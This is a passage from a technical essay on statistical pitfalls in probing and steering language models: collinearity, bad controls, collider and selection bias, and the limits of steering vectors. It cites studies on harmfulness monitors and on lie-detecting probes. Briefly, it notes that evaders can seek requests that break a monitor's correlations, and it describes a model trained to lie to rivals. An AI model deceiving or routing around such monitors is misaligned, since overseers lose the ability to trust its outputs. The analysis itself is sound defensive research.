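The lasso appeals to people who want to interpret a probe because it sets most weights to zero and leaves a short list of neurons. Mullainathan and Spiess (2017) showed in *Machine Learning* why such lists are hard to interpret. They randomly divided data on 51,808 American homes into ten parts and fitted a lasso to each, using about 150 characteristics to predict a home's value. They used the same penalty each time so that differences in tuning could not explain differences in the results.

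In every part, the lasso left more than half of the characteristics unused, but few were consistently used or unused across the parts. The predictions were about equally accurate each time. Correlated characteristics such as floor area and number of rooms can substitute for each other, and which of them the lasso keeps depends on chance differences between samples. An ordinary regression would show this through large standard errors, but the lasso's list of selected characteristics gives no sign of it.

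Each part of the housing data had more than 30 homes per characteristic, whereas a probe with 4,096 weights and 1,000 examples has only about a quarter of an example per weight. If the probe's inputs are as strongly correlated as the characteristics of homes, the set of neurons it uses should be even less stable.

A lasso probe may give one neuron a large weight and another none, even though both respond to harm equally strongly. To check for this, one can fit the probe on many random halves of the data and count how often it picks each neuron, or remove the chosen neurons and see whether a new probe does as well without them. The same problem can arise with probes that pick latents of a sparse autoencoder, since these can also be correlated. In the residual stream, the running total of activations between layers, individual entries have no special role, and rotating the space would change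 which ones the lasso chooses.

### How much fitted directions vary

Concept activation vectors are a good test of stability because the comparison examples are usually a random sample of the training data. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) trained 50 such vectors, each on a different random sample of N examples, and summed the variances of the vectors' entries. The total fell roughly as 1/N in image, tabular, text and combined image-text models. They also proved this rate for logistic regression under mild conditions. As N grows, the vectors converge to a fixed limit.

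That limit isn't necessarily the concept's direction. The proof treats the concept examples as fixed, so other examples of the same concept could lead to a different limit. Drawing more random images doesn't remove this dependence on the concept examples, and a commonly used image collection has only about 50 of them per concept. Wenkmann and Garreau cite a 2023 study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, in which vectors for the same concept had low cosine similarity when they came from different datasets.

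Conclusions can also vary when the concept vector is stable. Researchers often summarise a concept's influence on a class, such as zebras, by the TCAV score. This is the share of the class's images for which a small step along the concept vector would raise the network's score for that class. A TCAV score of 0.5 suggests no consistent effect. In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, the TCAV score remained about as variable with many random images as with a moderate number. They attribute this largely to images on which the step has almost no effect. The TCAV score counts only the sign of each effect, and a slight change in the vector can turn a tiny increase into a tiny decrease. Averaging the TCAV scores from several separate runs reduces the variance in proportion to the number of runs.

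Wenkmann and Garreau also report that different training methods gave very similar vectors. This seems to conflict with Sadeghi and Becker's cosines of 0.25 to 0.46. The penalty may explain the discrepancy, because two heavily penalised methods will both end up near the mean difference.

For language models, researchers more often report how much a probe's accuracy varies than how much its direction does, though two probes with the same accuracy could point in quite different directions. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) trained syntax probes with three random seeds on each of seven models. The standard deviation of their accuracy ranged from 0 to 6.4 percentage points and was largest on a Gemma model, where the three probes scored 60, 48 and 63 per cent. All the scores are multiples of 1/48 to within rounding, so the test set may have had only 48 examples, in which case a few answers account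 for much of the spread.

Repeating a run with the same seed can't show whether other solutions would also fit the data. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) retrained 864 probes on stored activations and reproduced every accuracy exactly, but it did not vary the seed, so training returned the same solution each time.

The labels still narrow the choice of direction considerably. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested probes that distinguish evaluations from ordinary use in six models. The trained probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.7, while random directions stayed close to 0.5 at every layer. Random directions must average 0.5, since reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.6 into 0.4, but these also varied little around that average. A random direction is therefore unlikely to separate the two kinds of text, even if many directions that do so exist.

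Steering vectors have a similar ambiguity. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) took vectors that change the formality, politeness or sentiment of a model's text and added random vectors at right angles to them. In two models, with ten random vectors per trait, the steering effect changed by an average of only 0.06 to 0.16 standard deviations, so behaviour alone can't identify one vector as the right one. The result doesn't show that different ways of estimating a steering vector disagree, because a random vector in thousands of dimensions usually has little overlap with whatever the later layers respond to.

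### Successive probes for one property

One can try to count the directions that carry a property by training a probe, projecting its direction out of the activations, training another probe on what is left, and repeating until held-out accuracy falls to chance. A long series of successful probes can look like evidence that the network stores the property many times.

The two-channel brain recordings, in which only channel 1 carries a signal, show why this is a mistake. Projecting out the best filter, (1, 2), changes the difference between the averages from (3, 0) to (2.4, −1.2). Although the recordings contain only one signal, a second probe along (2, −1), at right angles to the first, still classifies 90 per cent correctly, because projecting out the filter left much of the pattern behind.

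Projecting out the mean difference instead leaves only channel 2. The class averages are equal there, and accuracy falls to chance. For any property with two values, this single projection makes the class averages equal, and a linear regression for the label then gives every entry zero weight. With limited data, the estimated mean difference will be slightly off, so a probe may still detect some of the difference in new data.

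One can't count redundant copies of a property from the labels and activations alone. If the property always moves the activations along two directions at once, a₁ and a₂, its effect in the data lies along a single direction, a₁ + a₂. To separate the copies, one needs inputs on which only one of them changes, or an intervention inside the network that changes only one.

### When only the predictions matter

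When new inputs resemble the training data, collinearity makes a detector harder to interpret but doesn't harm its predictions. If harm and weapons go together as closely in use as in training, a probe that detects weapons will catch nearly as many harmful requests as one that detects harm, and its accuracy on held-out requests will be a fair estimate of its accuracy in use. Mullainathan and Spiess found the same with house prices. Their lasso's choice of characteristics was unstable, but on homes it had not been fitted to, it explained 43.3 per cent of the variance, against 41.7 per cent for a regression that used every characteristic.

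The reply fails when the correlation no longer holds. In the example with a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), suppose someone trains the readouts at ρ = 0.99 and uses them where harm and weapons are unrelated. The readout along a still makes 4 errors per 10,000 requests, while the one along a + b makes about 2,500 and the one along b about 5,000. People trying to get past a monitor may also look for requests where the correlation does not hold, such as harmful ones that mention no weapon.

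*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes with three random seeds to predict whether a language model's answer was correct. In ten of eleven models, the standard deviation of the probes' AUROC across seeds was below 0.02. When the probes were tested on a different dataset, it rose to about 0.20 in two of the models. One would expect this pattern if the training data did not determine a single direction for the probe. The paper suggests another possible cause, a mismatch between dataset and model, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

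To find such cases before using a detector, one can train probes with different seeds, samples and penalties and compare their scores on the new inputs. Where the scores differ substantially, the training data have not determined the answer. Agreement is weaker evidence that they have, because probes trained by similar methods may all make the same arbitrary choice, as ridge regression does with two copies of the label.

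The more direct remedy is to add inputs that have one property but not the other. Suppose harmfulness and the presence of weapons have a correlation of ρ = 0.99 across 1,000 requests. Adding 50 harmful requests without weapons and 50 harmless requests with them lowers the correlation to 0.81 and the variance inflation factor from 50 to about 3.

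## When adjusting or selecting creates a false association

A regression can estimate all its coefficients precisely if enough requests have one property but not the other. The coefficients may still measure different things, and some may show an effect that doesn't exist. This happens when an analyst adjusts for the wrong variable, or selects data based on something that the variables under study affect.

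### One regression, several questions

Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, explain the problem with a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of a stroke. Age and smoking may affect both, so the regression includes all three:

log-odds of stroke = β₀ + β₁·HIV + β₂·smoking + β₃·age

Medical papers often print such coefficients together in their second table, which suggests that they all measure the same kind of effect. Suppose age affects smoking, and both affect the risk of HIV infection. Then β₁ is the whole effect of HIV, but β₂ is only the part of smoking's effect that does not pass through HIV, because the regression holds HIV fixed. Similarly, β₃ leaves out any effect of age that passes through smoking or HIV.

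If an unmeasured factor such as stress affects both smoking and strokes, the estimate for HIV is still correct, because adjusting for smoking and age blocks every other path between HIV and strokes. But the estimate for smoking is confounded by stress. The estimate for age is also wrong, even though stress is unrelated to age, because both affect smoking, and so they become correlated among people who smoke equally. Westreich and Greenland recommend reporting only the coefficient that the model was built to estimate, or fitting a separate model for each effect of interest.

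The same applies to a regression of activations on several properties. In the two-property model, h = a·t + b·g + noise, the coefficient b describes the effect of mentioning a weapon when the request's harmfulness stays the same. If mentioning a weapon makes a fifth of harmless requests harmful, adding a weapon to all of them moves the average activation by 2b + 0.4a. Both answers are correct, but someone who wants to know the effect of adding weapons to prompts needs the second.

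Tennant, in *Table 2 Fallacy*, applies the warning to predictive models that people trust because they can see the coefficients. In a model of deaths from COVID-19, the importance of baldness depends on whether the model also includes age and sex. Tennant concludes that people shouldn't rank the features of a predictive model by importance, even if the model is transparent. A list of the neurons with the largest probe weights is such a ranking.

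The interpretability researcher Jiahai Feng shows in *Simpson's paradox* how far a coefficient depends on its companions. Start with any fitted regression

Y = βX + αZ + error

and replace the control Z by Z′ = Z + 2(β/α)X. Since αZ = αZ′ − 2βX, the same fit becomes

Y = −βX + αZ′ + error

Every prediction is unchanged, but the coefficient on X has the opposite sign.

Suppose the price of a flat, in thousands of pounds, is price = 5·area − 20·rooms. Here X is the number of rooms and Z is the area in square metres, so Z′ = area − 8·rooms is the area left over after allowing eight square metres per room. The equation is now price = 5·(leftover area) + 20·rooms. An extra room lowers the price by £20,000 if the total area stays fixed, and raises it by £20,000 if the room adds eight square metres. An estate agent can't determine from the data which of these is "the" effect of a room.

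With activations, the choice of control can turn a direction instead of reversing a sign. Suppose a researcher adjusts for how alarming a request sounds, and the alarm score happens to be s = t + g. Substituting g = s − t gives

h = (a − b)·t + b·s + noise

With a = (2, 0) and b = (1, 1), the coefficient on harm is (1, −1), 45 degrees away from a. Among requests with s = 0, the harmful ones never mention a weapon and the harmless ones always do, so the comparison mixes harm with not mentioning a weapon. Feng remarks that it is often extremely unclear which variables to control in interpretability, where the systems are deterministic and everything may be perfectly correlated.

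### Good and bad controls

The alarm score is a bad control because harm and weapons both affect it. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) gives a general rule for choosing controls. To estimate the effect of X on Y, one draws an arrow from each cause to its effects, then chooses controls that block every non-causal path between X and Y without blocking a causal path or opening a new non-causal one. A common cause of X and Y is a good control, but a mediator, which lies on a causal path from X to Y, is a bad one for estimating the total effect. A collider, such as the alarm score, is also a bad control, and so to a lesser extent is anything it affects.

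One of their examples is a paradox about birth weight. Babies of smokers die more often than babies of non-smokers, but among babies with low birth weight, those of smokers die less often. This can happen even if smoking doesn't protect them, because a non-smoker's baby must have some other reason for its low weight, such as malnutrition or a birth defect, which may be more dangerous than smoking.

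A rule of thumb in econometrics is to adjust only for variables settled before X. Cinelli and colleagues show that this is neither necessary nor sufficient to avoid bias. Suppose a researcher adjusts for prompt length when estimating how harm changes the activations. Professional testers write longer and more harmful prompts than the public does, and prompts containing code are also longer and have different activations. Testers and the public use code equally often, but among prompts of the same length, the testers' prompts contain less code. Adjusting for length therefore correlates harm with the absence of code, which biases the estimate. If length also affects the activations, leaving it out biases the estimate too. Adjusting for both length and code avoids both biases.

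Adjusting for a variable that affects only the label can also increase bias. Suppose a coin toss determines part of the label t, and an unmeasured property that is correlated with the rest of t also affects the activations. Adjusting for the coin toss removes the random part of t. In a linear model, this multiplies the existing bias by 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of t's variance that the coin toss explains. Collinearity inflates variances by the same factor.

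### Adjusting for another layer

A network's layers form a causal chain from the prompt to the output, which makes it unusually easy to see which variables are bad controls.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how harm in the prompt affects the activations at layer 20. The prompt affects layer 20 only through layer 10, so adjusting for layer 10 removes some or all of the effect. Adjusting only for the layer-10 activation at the same token position leaves the part of the effect that arrives from earlier positions. Adjusting for the layer-10 activations at all positions would remove the whole effect, because one could in principle calculate layer 20 exactly from them.

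Adjusting for something later is more treacherous. A researcher might compare only requests with the same output in order to show that a direction for harm doesn't merely reflect the coming refusal. Let h be one entry of the activation and o the network's tendency to refuse:

h = βt + e

o = h + ct + e′

The term ct is the influence of harm on refusal through other positions, and e and e′ are independent noise with equal variance. Regressing h on t alone gives β. Adding o to the regression changes the coefficient on t to

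(β − c)/2

If β = 1 and c = 0, adjusting for refusal halves the estimated effect. If β = c = 1, the effect disappears. If β = 0 and c = 1, harm doesn't affect this entry, but the adjusted coefficient is −0.5. This is because, among requests that the network is equally inclined to refuse, the harmless ones tend to have a higher h, which offsets their lack of harm. If β and c are both zero, the adjusted coefficient is also zero. Cinelli and colleagues note this exception for a control that only the outcome affects, where the adjusted estimate has the wrong size but can still be used to test whether there is any effect.

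Holding an earlier layer fixed is correct when the question is how harm affects a later layer through paths that bypass the earlier one. Doing this by regression still fails if an unmeasured feature of the prompt affects both layers. Harm and that feature both affect the earlier layer, so adjusting for it creates a false association between them. In a network, one can instead set the earlier layer's activations directly.

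### Conditional probing

In *Conditional probing* (2021), Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues deliberately adjust for another layer. They wanted to know what a layer adds to the word vectors that enter the network. The usual comparison trains one probe on the layer's activations φ and another on the word vectors B, and subtracts:

Perf(φ) − Perf(B)

This can go wrong when the two hold different information. A layer that encoded only the exceptions to each word's usual part of speech would do worse than the word vectors, although it contained exactly what they lack. Conditional probing therefore gives both probes the word vectors:

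Perf([B; φ]) − Perf([B; 0])

The brackets mean that the probe receives the two vectors joined end to end, and the zeros fill the place of φ.

Hewitt and Liang had suggested that probes might be less accurate on ELMo's second layer because word identity is harder to read there. Hewitt and colleagues tested this explanation with conditional probing. By the usual comparison, the first layer added 0.20 bits of information about part of speech to the word vectors, and the second added 0.16. By conditional probing, they added 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent decline came from information that was already in the word vectors. In RoBERTa, a transformer with twelve layers, part-of-speech information missing from the word vectors also survived into deeper layers than the usual comparison suggested. For sentiment and for names of people and places, conditioning did not change the trend across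 layers.

This use is safe because the word vectors come before the layer and the claim is about decodability. The score measures how much easier the property becomes to predict when a probe can also read φ, not how the property affects φ. If a layer merely passes on what the word vectors hold, the conditional score may be zero even though the layer encodes the property. The score can also be positive when φ contains nothing about the property. Suppose B is a signal plus a disturbance, and φ is the disturbance alone. Reading φ as well as B then improves the prediction. Checking that φ also predicts the property by itself rules out this case. ELMo's layers pass this check because they beat the word vectors in the usual comparison.

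Conditioning on a later layer would instead measure what a linear probe can get from an earlier layer but not from the later one. If the network copies a property forward perfectly, the result is zero, however strongly the earlier layer encodes that property.

### The suppressor as a collider

A decoder adjusts for other variables whether or not the researcher means it to, because each weight describes what one feature adds to all the rest. Weichwald and colleagues turned this into rules for brain recordings, based on two tests of each feature. An encoding model tests whether the feature, taken alone, varies with the experimental condition, and a decoding model tests whether it improves an ideal decoder that already has all the other features.

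| Varies with the condition | Improves the decoder | If the condition is a stimulus | If the condition is a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | An effect of the stimulus | Possibly a cause of the response |
| Yes | No | An effect, but only through other features | Not a direct cause |
| No | Yes | Not an effect, but provides context | Not a cause, but provides context |
| No | No | Neither | Neither |

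The rules assume that causal influences never cancel exactly, so a lack of correlation implies that there is no connection. A "direct" connection is direct only relative to the measured features.

Features that improve the decoder without varying with the condition are the suppressors of the two-channel example. The simplest causal structure that produces one is

S → X₁ ← X₂

where S is the stimulus. It reproduces the numbers of that example exactly. Let S be +1 or −1, let X₂ have variance 0.15, and let

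X₁ = 1.5·S − 2·X₂ + noise

with a noise variance of 0.42. The variance of X₁ within each condition is then 4 × 0.15 + 0.42 = 1.02, and its covariance with X₂ is −2 × 0.15 = −0.30, as in the recordings. The stimulus doesn't affect X₂, and X₂ alone says nothing about the stimulus. But X₁ is a collider, and a decoder that uses X₁ conditions on it. If X₁ is zero, the two conditions are equally likely. If X₂ is 0.5 as well, it must have pushed X₁ down by 1, so something else pushed X₁ up by 1, and the odds in favour of S = +1 are more than a thousand to one.

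*cc-Shapley* (2026), a paper on feature-importance scores, describes suppression and collider bias as two aspects of the same phenomenon. Scores computed from one feature at a time avoid both because they don't condition on anything, but they remain open to confounding. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) states that methods for explaining models usually don't distinguish a suppressor from a confounder, although the consequences differ, because a model that relies on a confounder may fail on new data where the confounder is absent.

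Weichwald and colleagues argue that features like X₂, which neuroscientists had treated as a nuisance, are informative if one compares the two kinds of model. A feature that doesn't respond to the stimulus but helps to decode it must either influence some of the other features or share a cause with them. If one assumes that no common cause is missing from the data, it must influence some of them. An earlier study used this reasoning to conclude that fast gamma rhythms in the brain influence a slower rhythm over the areas that control movement.

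Comparing an encoding model with a decoder can also separate direct from indirect effects. Weichwald and colleagues recorded brain activity from eighteen men who were told either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. In the encoding model, some rhythms in higher areas, including the precuneus and the anterior cingulate cortex, responded to the instruction. These rhythms added nothing to the decoder, which suggests that they changed only because other brain processes had changed. The instruction probably affected rhythms over areas for movement or vision directly. Researchers who have only a linear decoder can get the encoding results from the pattern transform if the data are normally distributed.

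These rules fit less well within a single layer of a network. Entries of the same layer don't act on one another, so a correlation between them comes from the prompt or from earlier layers. If a probe gives almost no weight to an entry that varies with the property, the other entries in the layer probably carry the same information already. They can't have passed the property on to it. With finite data, a weight near zero also doesn't prove that the entry adds nothing. The rules fit better when the features come from different layers, although the researcher then already knows the direction of causation.

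For probes of behaviour, a collider can combine with an unmeasured common cause. Suppose some process H makes a model refuse and also affects X₁, while X₂ affects X₁ as well:

X₂ → X₁ ← H → refusal

A probe for refusal will give weight to both X₁ and X₂, and neither causes the refusal.

### Keeping only some of the inputs

Selecting inputs by a collider has the same effect as adjusting for it, even if the collider never appears in a regression.

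Suppose harm and mentions of weapons are independent and each is present in half of all requests, so that the four combinations are equally common. Someone then keeps only requests that have at least one of the two. Three combinations remain, each a third of the data. Among harmful requests, half mention a weapon, so g averages 0. Among harmless requests, all of them do, so g averages 1. The correlation between t and g has gone from 0 to −0.5, and the mean difference is

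Δ = (a + 0·b) − (−a + 1·b) = 2a − b

Nobody has changed the network or mislabelled anything, but the direction now leans away from weapons.

Training a harmfulness probe only on refused prompts could realistically create a false association. Researchers might reasonably choose such prompts because the probe can't succeed by detecting refusal if the model refused them all. But refusal has causes other than harm. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that steering along a refusal direction makes a model refuse without reversing its judgement that a request is harmless. Their summary of the work, posted under the same title, notes that models may also refuse requests that they internally judge to be harmless. If the only other trigger for refusal is a mention of a weapon, every harmless prompt in the refused set mentions one.

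The damage depends on how strongly the second property moves the activations. Take a = (1, 0), b = (0, 3) and noise with variance one in each direction, and put the threshold halfway between the averages of the two classes. The table shows how often each readout is right:

| Request | Refused | Along a | Discriminant | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, mentions a weapon | Yes | 84% | 75% | 24% |
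| Harmful, no weapon | Yes | 84% | 97% | 100% |
| Harmless, mentions a weapon | Yes | 84% | 90% | 96% |
| Harmless, no weapon | No | 84% | 51% | 0.1% |

The discriminant classifies 87 per cent of new refused prompts correctly, more than the true direction does. On the ordinary harmless requests that the filter removed, it does no better than chance, and the mean difference classifies nearly all of them as harmful.

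If refusal depends only on t and g, there is an easy repair. Comparing harmful with harmless prompts that all mention a weapon gives 2a again, even within the refused set. But refusal depends on the activations. Suppose the model refuses when u·h exceeds some threshold, and harm makes refusal more likely. Among prompts with the same g, the harmless ones that it refuses will tend to be those where the noise happened to push towards refusal. With normally distributed noise of covariance Σ, the difference is then

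2a − kΣu

for some positive k. Adjusting for weapons doesn't remove the second term, and neither does adjusting for any other label, except to the extent that the label explains the noise.

Other filters produce other correlations from the same independent properties. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) generated 25 responses to each prompt and kept the prompt only if at least 80 per cent of them clearly refused or at least 80 per cent clearly complied. This gives clean examples of refusal, as intended. But suppose a model always refuses prompts that involve both harm and a weapon, never refuses those that involve neither, and refuses the rest about half the time. The filter then removes every prompt on which t and g differ. Their correlation becomes 1, and the remaining data show only their combined effect, 2(a + b).

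Researchers also commonly filter examples by a model's knowledge. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) used dishonest answers to train probes only if the model had answered correctly when asked for its belief. For spam detection, it kept test emails only if the model's own judgement agreed with the label. Such filtering is reasonable because a false answer isn't a lie if the model lacks the correct information, but a correct answer doesn't guarantee knowledge. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) notes that a model can answer that Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden because it has stored the fact or because the name sounds Swedish, and finds that different parts of the network matter in the two cases. Since knowledge and easy cues both lead to correct answers, keeping only correct answers can make the two negatively correlated, because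 the remaining examples where the model lacks the fact probably contain a cue.

### How large the effect is in practice

The arithmetic above proves that selection can change a probe's direction. No one has yet measured how much it does so in real probing datasets filtered by a model's behaviour, though two recent studies come close, using different approaches.

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) measured a large effect of selection on a probe, with conversations selected by context instead of behaviour. A prompt gave the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it was supposed to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true bit and the prescribed answer are identical in conversations with allies, but unrelated when both kinds of conversation are included. In a Gemma model trained by reinforcement learning until it always lied to rivals, a truth probe fitted only on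 ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival ones. A probe fitted on both kinds scored 1.000, so the low score didn't mean that the model had lost or hidden the truth.

The probe fitted on both kinds also had about twice as many examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection. Identical labelling also doesn't force a probe to fail. In two models that gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, the ally-only probes scored 0.815 and 0.969. In another experiment, two probes for a Llama model were both perfect on conversations with allies but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals, so the selected data couldn't determine which to choose. This is selection without a collider, because the context is a cause of the prescribed answer and not its effect.

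Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, did select on behaviour, but measured a model's reasoning instead of a probe. They gave models arithmetic problems, changed an intermediate value, and checked whether the answer changed as it should. GLM-5.3's answer did so in 50.7 per cent of 1,000 problems, and in 58.1 per cent of those whose original version it had solved. All four models that made some errors showed a gap in this direction, of 1.6 to 7.4 percentage points, though only two of the gaps were statistically clear. The solved problems tended to have fewer steps, and answers to such problems more often changed as they should. Differences in the number of steps account for 43 per cent of GLM-5.3's gap, but this association doesn't show that difficulty caused that part of it. Pan and Pan detected no shortcuts in these runs,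 so they don't attribute the gap to a collider.

They also give an exact formula for the gap, which holds for any quantity A and any filter:

average of A among the kept − average of A among all = Cov(A, kept) / P(kept)

Here "kept" is 1 for inputs that pass the filter and 0 for the others. The formula isn't specific to reasoning, so A can be an activation. In the example of refused prompts, the filter keeps half of the harmless requests, and the covariance between h and "kept" is b/2, so the average h of the harmless requests moves by b. The filter keeps all the harmful requests, so their average doesn't move, and the mean difference changes from 2a to 2a − b.

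Someone who filters prompts by a model's answers can calculate this shift if they also store the activations of the prompts that fail the filter, since they have already run the model on all of them. A doctor who studies only the patients of a clinic can't calculate it, because no one examined the people who stayed at home.

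## What a steering vector's effect shows

A steering experiment can show that a vector changed a model's output, but this isn't enough to show what the vector represents. The researcher runs the same prompt twice, once normally and once with a multiple of the vector added to the activations. Nothing else differs between the runs, so the vector must have caused any difference in the output. Steering therefore seems to avoid the confounding and selection that distort comparisons between different inputs.

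### A compound treatment

Suppose a researcher builds a steering vector for harm from requests in which harm and mentions of weapons are correlated. Half the mean difference is a + ρb, so adding the vector pushes the activations towards both properties at once. If the output depends on u·h, where u is the weight vector of the later layers, steering with strength α changes it by

α(u·a + ρ·u·b)

With a = (2, 0), b = (1, 1) and ρ = 0.8, the steering vector is (2.8, 0.8). The table shows how adding each vector once would change the output of three different networks:

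| Later layers (u) | Harm alone (a) | Weapons alone (b) | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| (2, −7) | 4 | −5 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 3.6 |

The network with u = (0, 1) doesn't use harm, yet the vector "for harm" changes its output. With u = (2, −7), the network uses harm, but steering does nothing because the two effects cancel. With u = (1, 1), a push of length one along the contaminated vector changes the output by 1.24, compared with 1 for the pure vector a. So a large steering effect isn't evidence that a vector is pure. Testing more prompts won't show whether it is, because every run adds the same mixture.

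Epidemiologists have argued about a similar problem with obesity. In 2008, Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman objected to studies of how obesity affects mortality, because people can lose weight in many ways, such as exercise, surgery or smoking, and these may affect survival differently even if they lead to the same weight. Hernán and Taubman preferred to discuss things that one can actually change, such as how much soda people drink. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal diagrams, replied in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018) and defended treating obesity as a cause.

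The economist John DiNardo, quoted in Healthcare Economist's *John DiNardo hates Freakonomics* (2008), gives the example of Redux, a weight-loss drug linked to heart problems. These seem to have come from the drug's side effects rather than the weight loss. DiNardo therefore thinks it makes more sense to discuss the effect of Redux, or of exercise, than the effect of obesity.

A steering vector is a list of several thousand numbers, so adding it is a well-defined intervention, and one can test whether it makes the model refuse more often. A positive result doesn't establish that making a request seem more harmful makes the model refuse more often, because other ways of making a request seem harmful, such as rewriting it, may have a different effect.

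### Steering at equal side effect

If a vector may contain more than the property it is named after, it matters how one builds it. But steering vectors are hard to compare, because almost any vector will change the output if one adds enough of it. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared directions at equal side effect. They took 200 sentences from Wikipedia and measured how much steering changed the model's predictions of the next token:

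K = average of KL(p₀ ‖ p₁)

Here p₀ and p₁ are the model's probabilities for the next token without and with steering. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero if they are identical and grows as they become more different. Sadeghi and Becker first added the mean difference at a tenth of the activation's length (a hundredth in Gemma) and recorded K. They then estimated every other direction's effect at the strength that gave the same K.

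Sadeghi and Becker steered three models, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, along the directions of the penalised discriminant, which turns towards the mean difference as the penalty λ grows. In each model, they tested 13 penalties and the mean difference. For truthfulness, they measured how much steering raised the log-likelihood of a true answer relative to the false answer with the highest likelihood. For sentiment, they cut reviews off after 24 words, added "Overall, the experience was", and measured the log-odds of words like "great" against words like "terrible".

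In all six combinations of model and property, the best steering direction lay closer to the mean difference than the best probe did. To find the best direction, Sadeghi and Becker chose λ on half of the held-out data and tested that choice on the other half. Probing works best near λ = τ, the average within-class variance. The table gives steering effects as multiples of the mean difference's effect.

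| | λ = τ | Best λ | λ = τ, matched texts | Best λ, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 0.21 | 1.01 | 0.29 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.19 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.30 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 0.76 | 1.31 | 0.22 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 1.56 | 0.34 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.54 | 0.99 |

For truthfulness, steering along a direction near the best probe had only 21 to 64 per cent of the mean difference's effect in the main experiment. For sentiment, an intermediate direction beat the mean difference by 27 to 56 per cent, but this gain vanished in two models and shrank in the third when Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for probing and steering. The probe had originally read up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained only 24 words and the added phrase. Gemma's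 figure of 1.87 mostly reflects a weaker mean difference, whose effect fell by two thirds when they removed an instruction from the prompt.

They then repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model. The best steering direction was closer to the mean difference in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and property. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where steering along the mean difference slightly favoured false answers. In four of the 59, the ranges of near-best directions for probing and steering overlapped. At some layers, steering had so little effect that the best direction is not very informative.

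Rotating the activations towards a direction, instead of adding it, gave the same ordering in the four combinations where rotation could reach the same side effect. But with rotation, an intermediate direction beat the mean difference on truthfulness by 73 per cent in LLaMA and 40 per cent in Qwen. Sadeghi and Becker warn against reading much into these gains, because only for those directions did their method rotate activations more readily on the test questions than on neutral text.

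Most of the additive results fit the assumption that only the part of a push along the mean difference affects behaviour. Directions near the best probe had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and the budget allowed pushes along them to be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as large as pushes along the mean difference, so they should have about a third to two thirds of its effect. This calculation correctly predicted where steering would work best in all six cases. It underestimated the effect on sentiment in LLaMA and Qwen, so something outside the mean difference also steered those models.

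The result makes sense if a probe's weights serve partly to cancel noise when one reads an activation, because adding those weights to the activation doesn't cancel anything. But the mean difference could also steer well because it includes a second property that affects the output, as with u = (1, 1) above.

Sadeghi and Becker also moved directions between models, using linear maps fitted to neutral text. Probe weights and steering vectors need different maps because they change differently when the coordinates change. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of their above-chance AUROC, and the transferred mean-difference steering vectors kept 44 to 93 per cent of their steering effect. The steering vector kept a smaller share than the probe in 11 of 12 cases. All 12 cases come from the same three models, and imperfect maps may explain some of the loss.

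The paper lists several other limitations. It tests truthfulness on a single dataset, which also supplied the examples for the vectors. It measures changes in likelihood, which may not change the model's answer. It also measures side effects on neutral text, so directions with the same K may disrupt the task itself to different degrees.

### A vector for a word

A common side effect of steering is that the model prefers a particular answer, and neutral text is a poor test for this. A model would rarely write "contradiction" in a Wikipedia sentence, so a vector that makes the model favour this word might barely change K.

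*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) reports such a vector in a logic task. The model reads a premise and a hypothesis and should answer "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise or "contradiction" if the premise rules it out. For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", while "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to Alice". Llama-3.2-1B answered "entailment" almost every time, and on a set of 16,384 problems it missed all 4,957 contradictions.

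Yuan and Vlachos tried to repair this with a steering vector. They took the average activation on 100 contradictions that the model got right with the help of worked examples, subtracted the average on 100 that it got wrong, and added the resulting vector at layer 13 of 16. The model's right answers ended in the word "contradiction" and its wrong ones in "entailment", so reasoning correctly was perfectly correlated with writing a particular word (ρ = 1), and the vector could have represented either.

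When Yuan and Vlachos applied the vector only to the kinds of problem that the model had failed, accuracy on them rose to 100 per cent. When they then applied it to 500 entailment problems of kinds that the model already handled well, accuracy fell from 99.6 to 40.4 per cent, and false "contradiction" answers rose from 2 to 298.

Other tests suggested that the vector acted on the word "contradiction". On three other reasoning benchmarks, adding a constant to the model's output score for that word gave exactly the same accuracy as the vector. Steering only while the model wrote the label had the full effect, whereas steering only while it wrote its reasoning corrected nothing. In a Qwen model, a vector built the same way pushed towards "entailment" instead.

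Changing how they built the vector didn't help. Using the main direction of variation among the activations, in place of the mean difference, still reduced accuracy on the entailment problems to 44.2 per cent. With vectors built from a standard dataset of everyday sentences, accuracy on problems that the model could already solve fell to 35.4 per cent. Yuan and Vlachos propose three other repairs but report no results for them:

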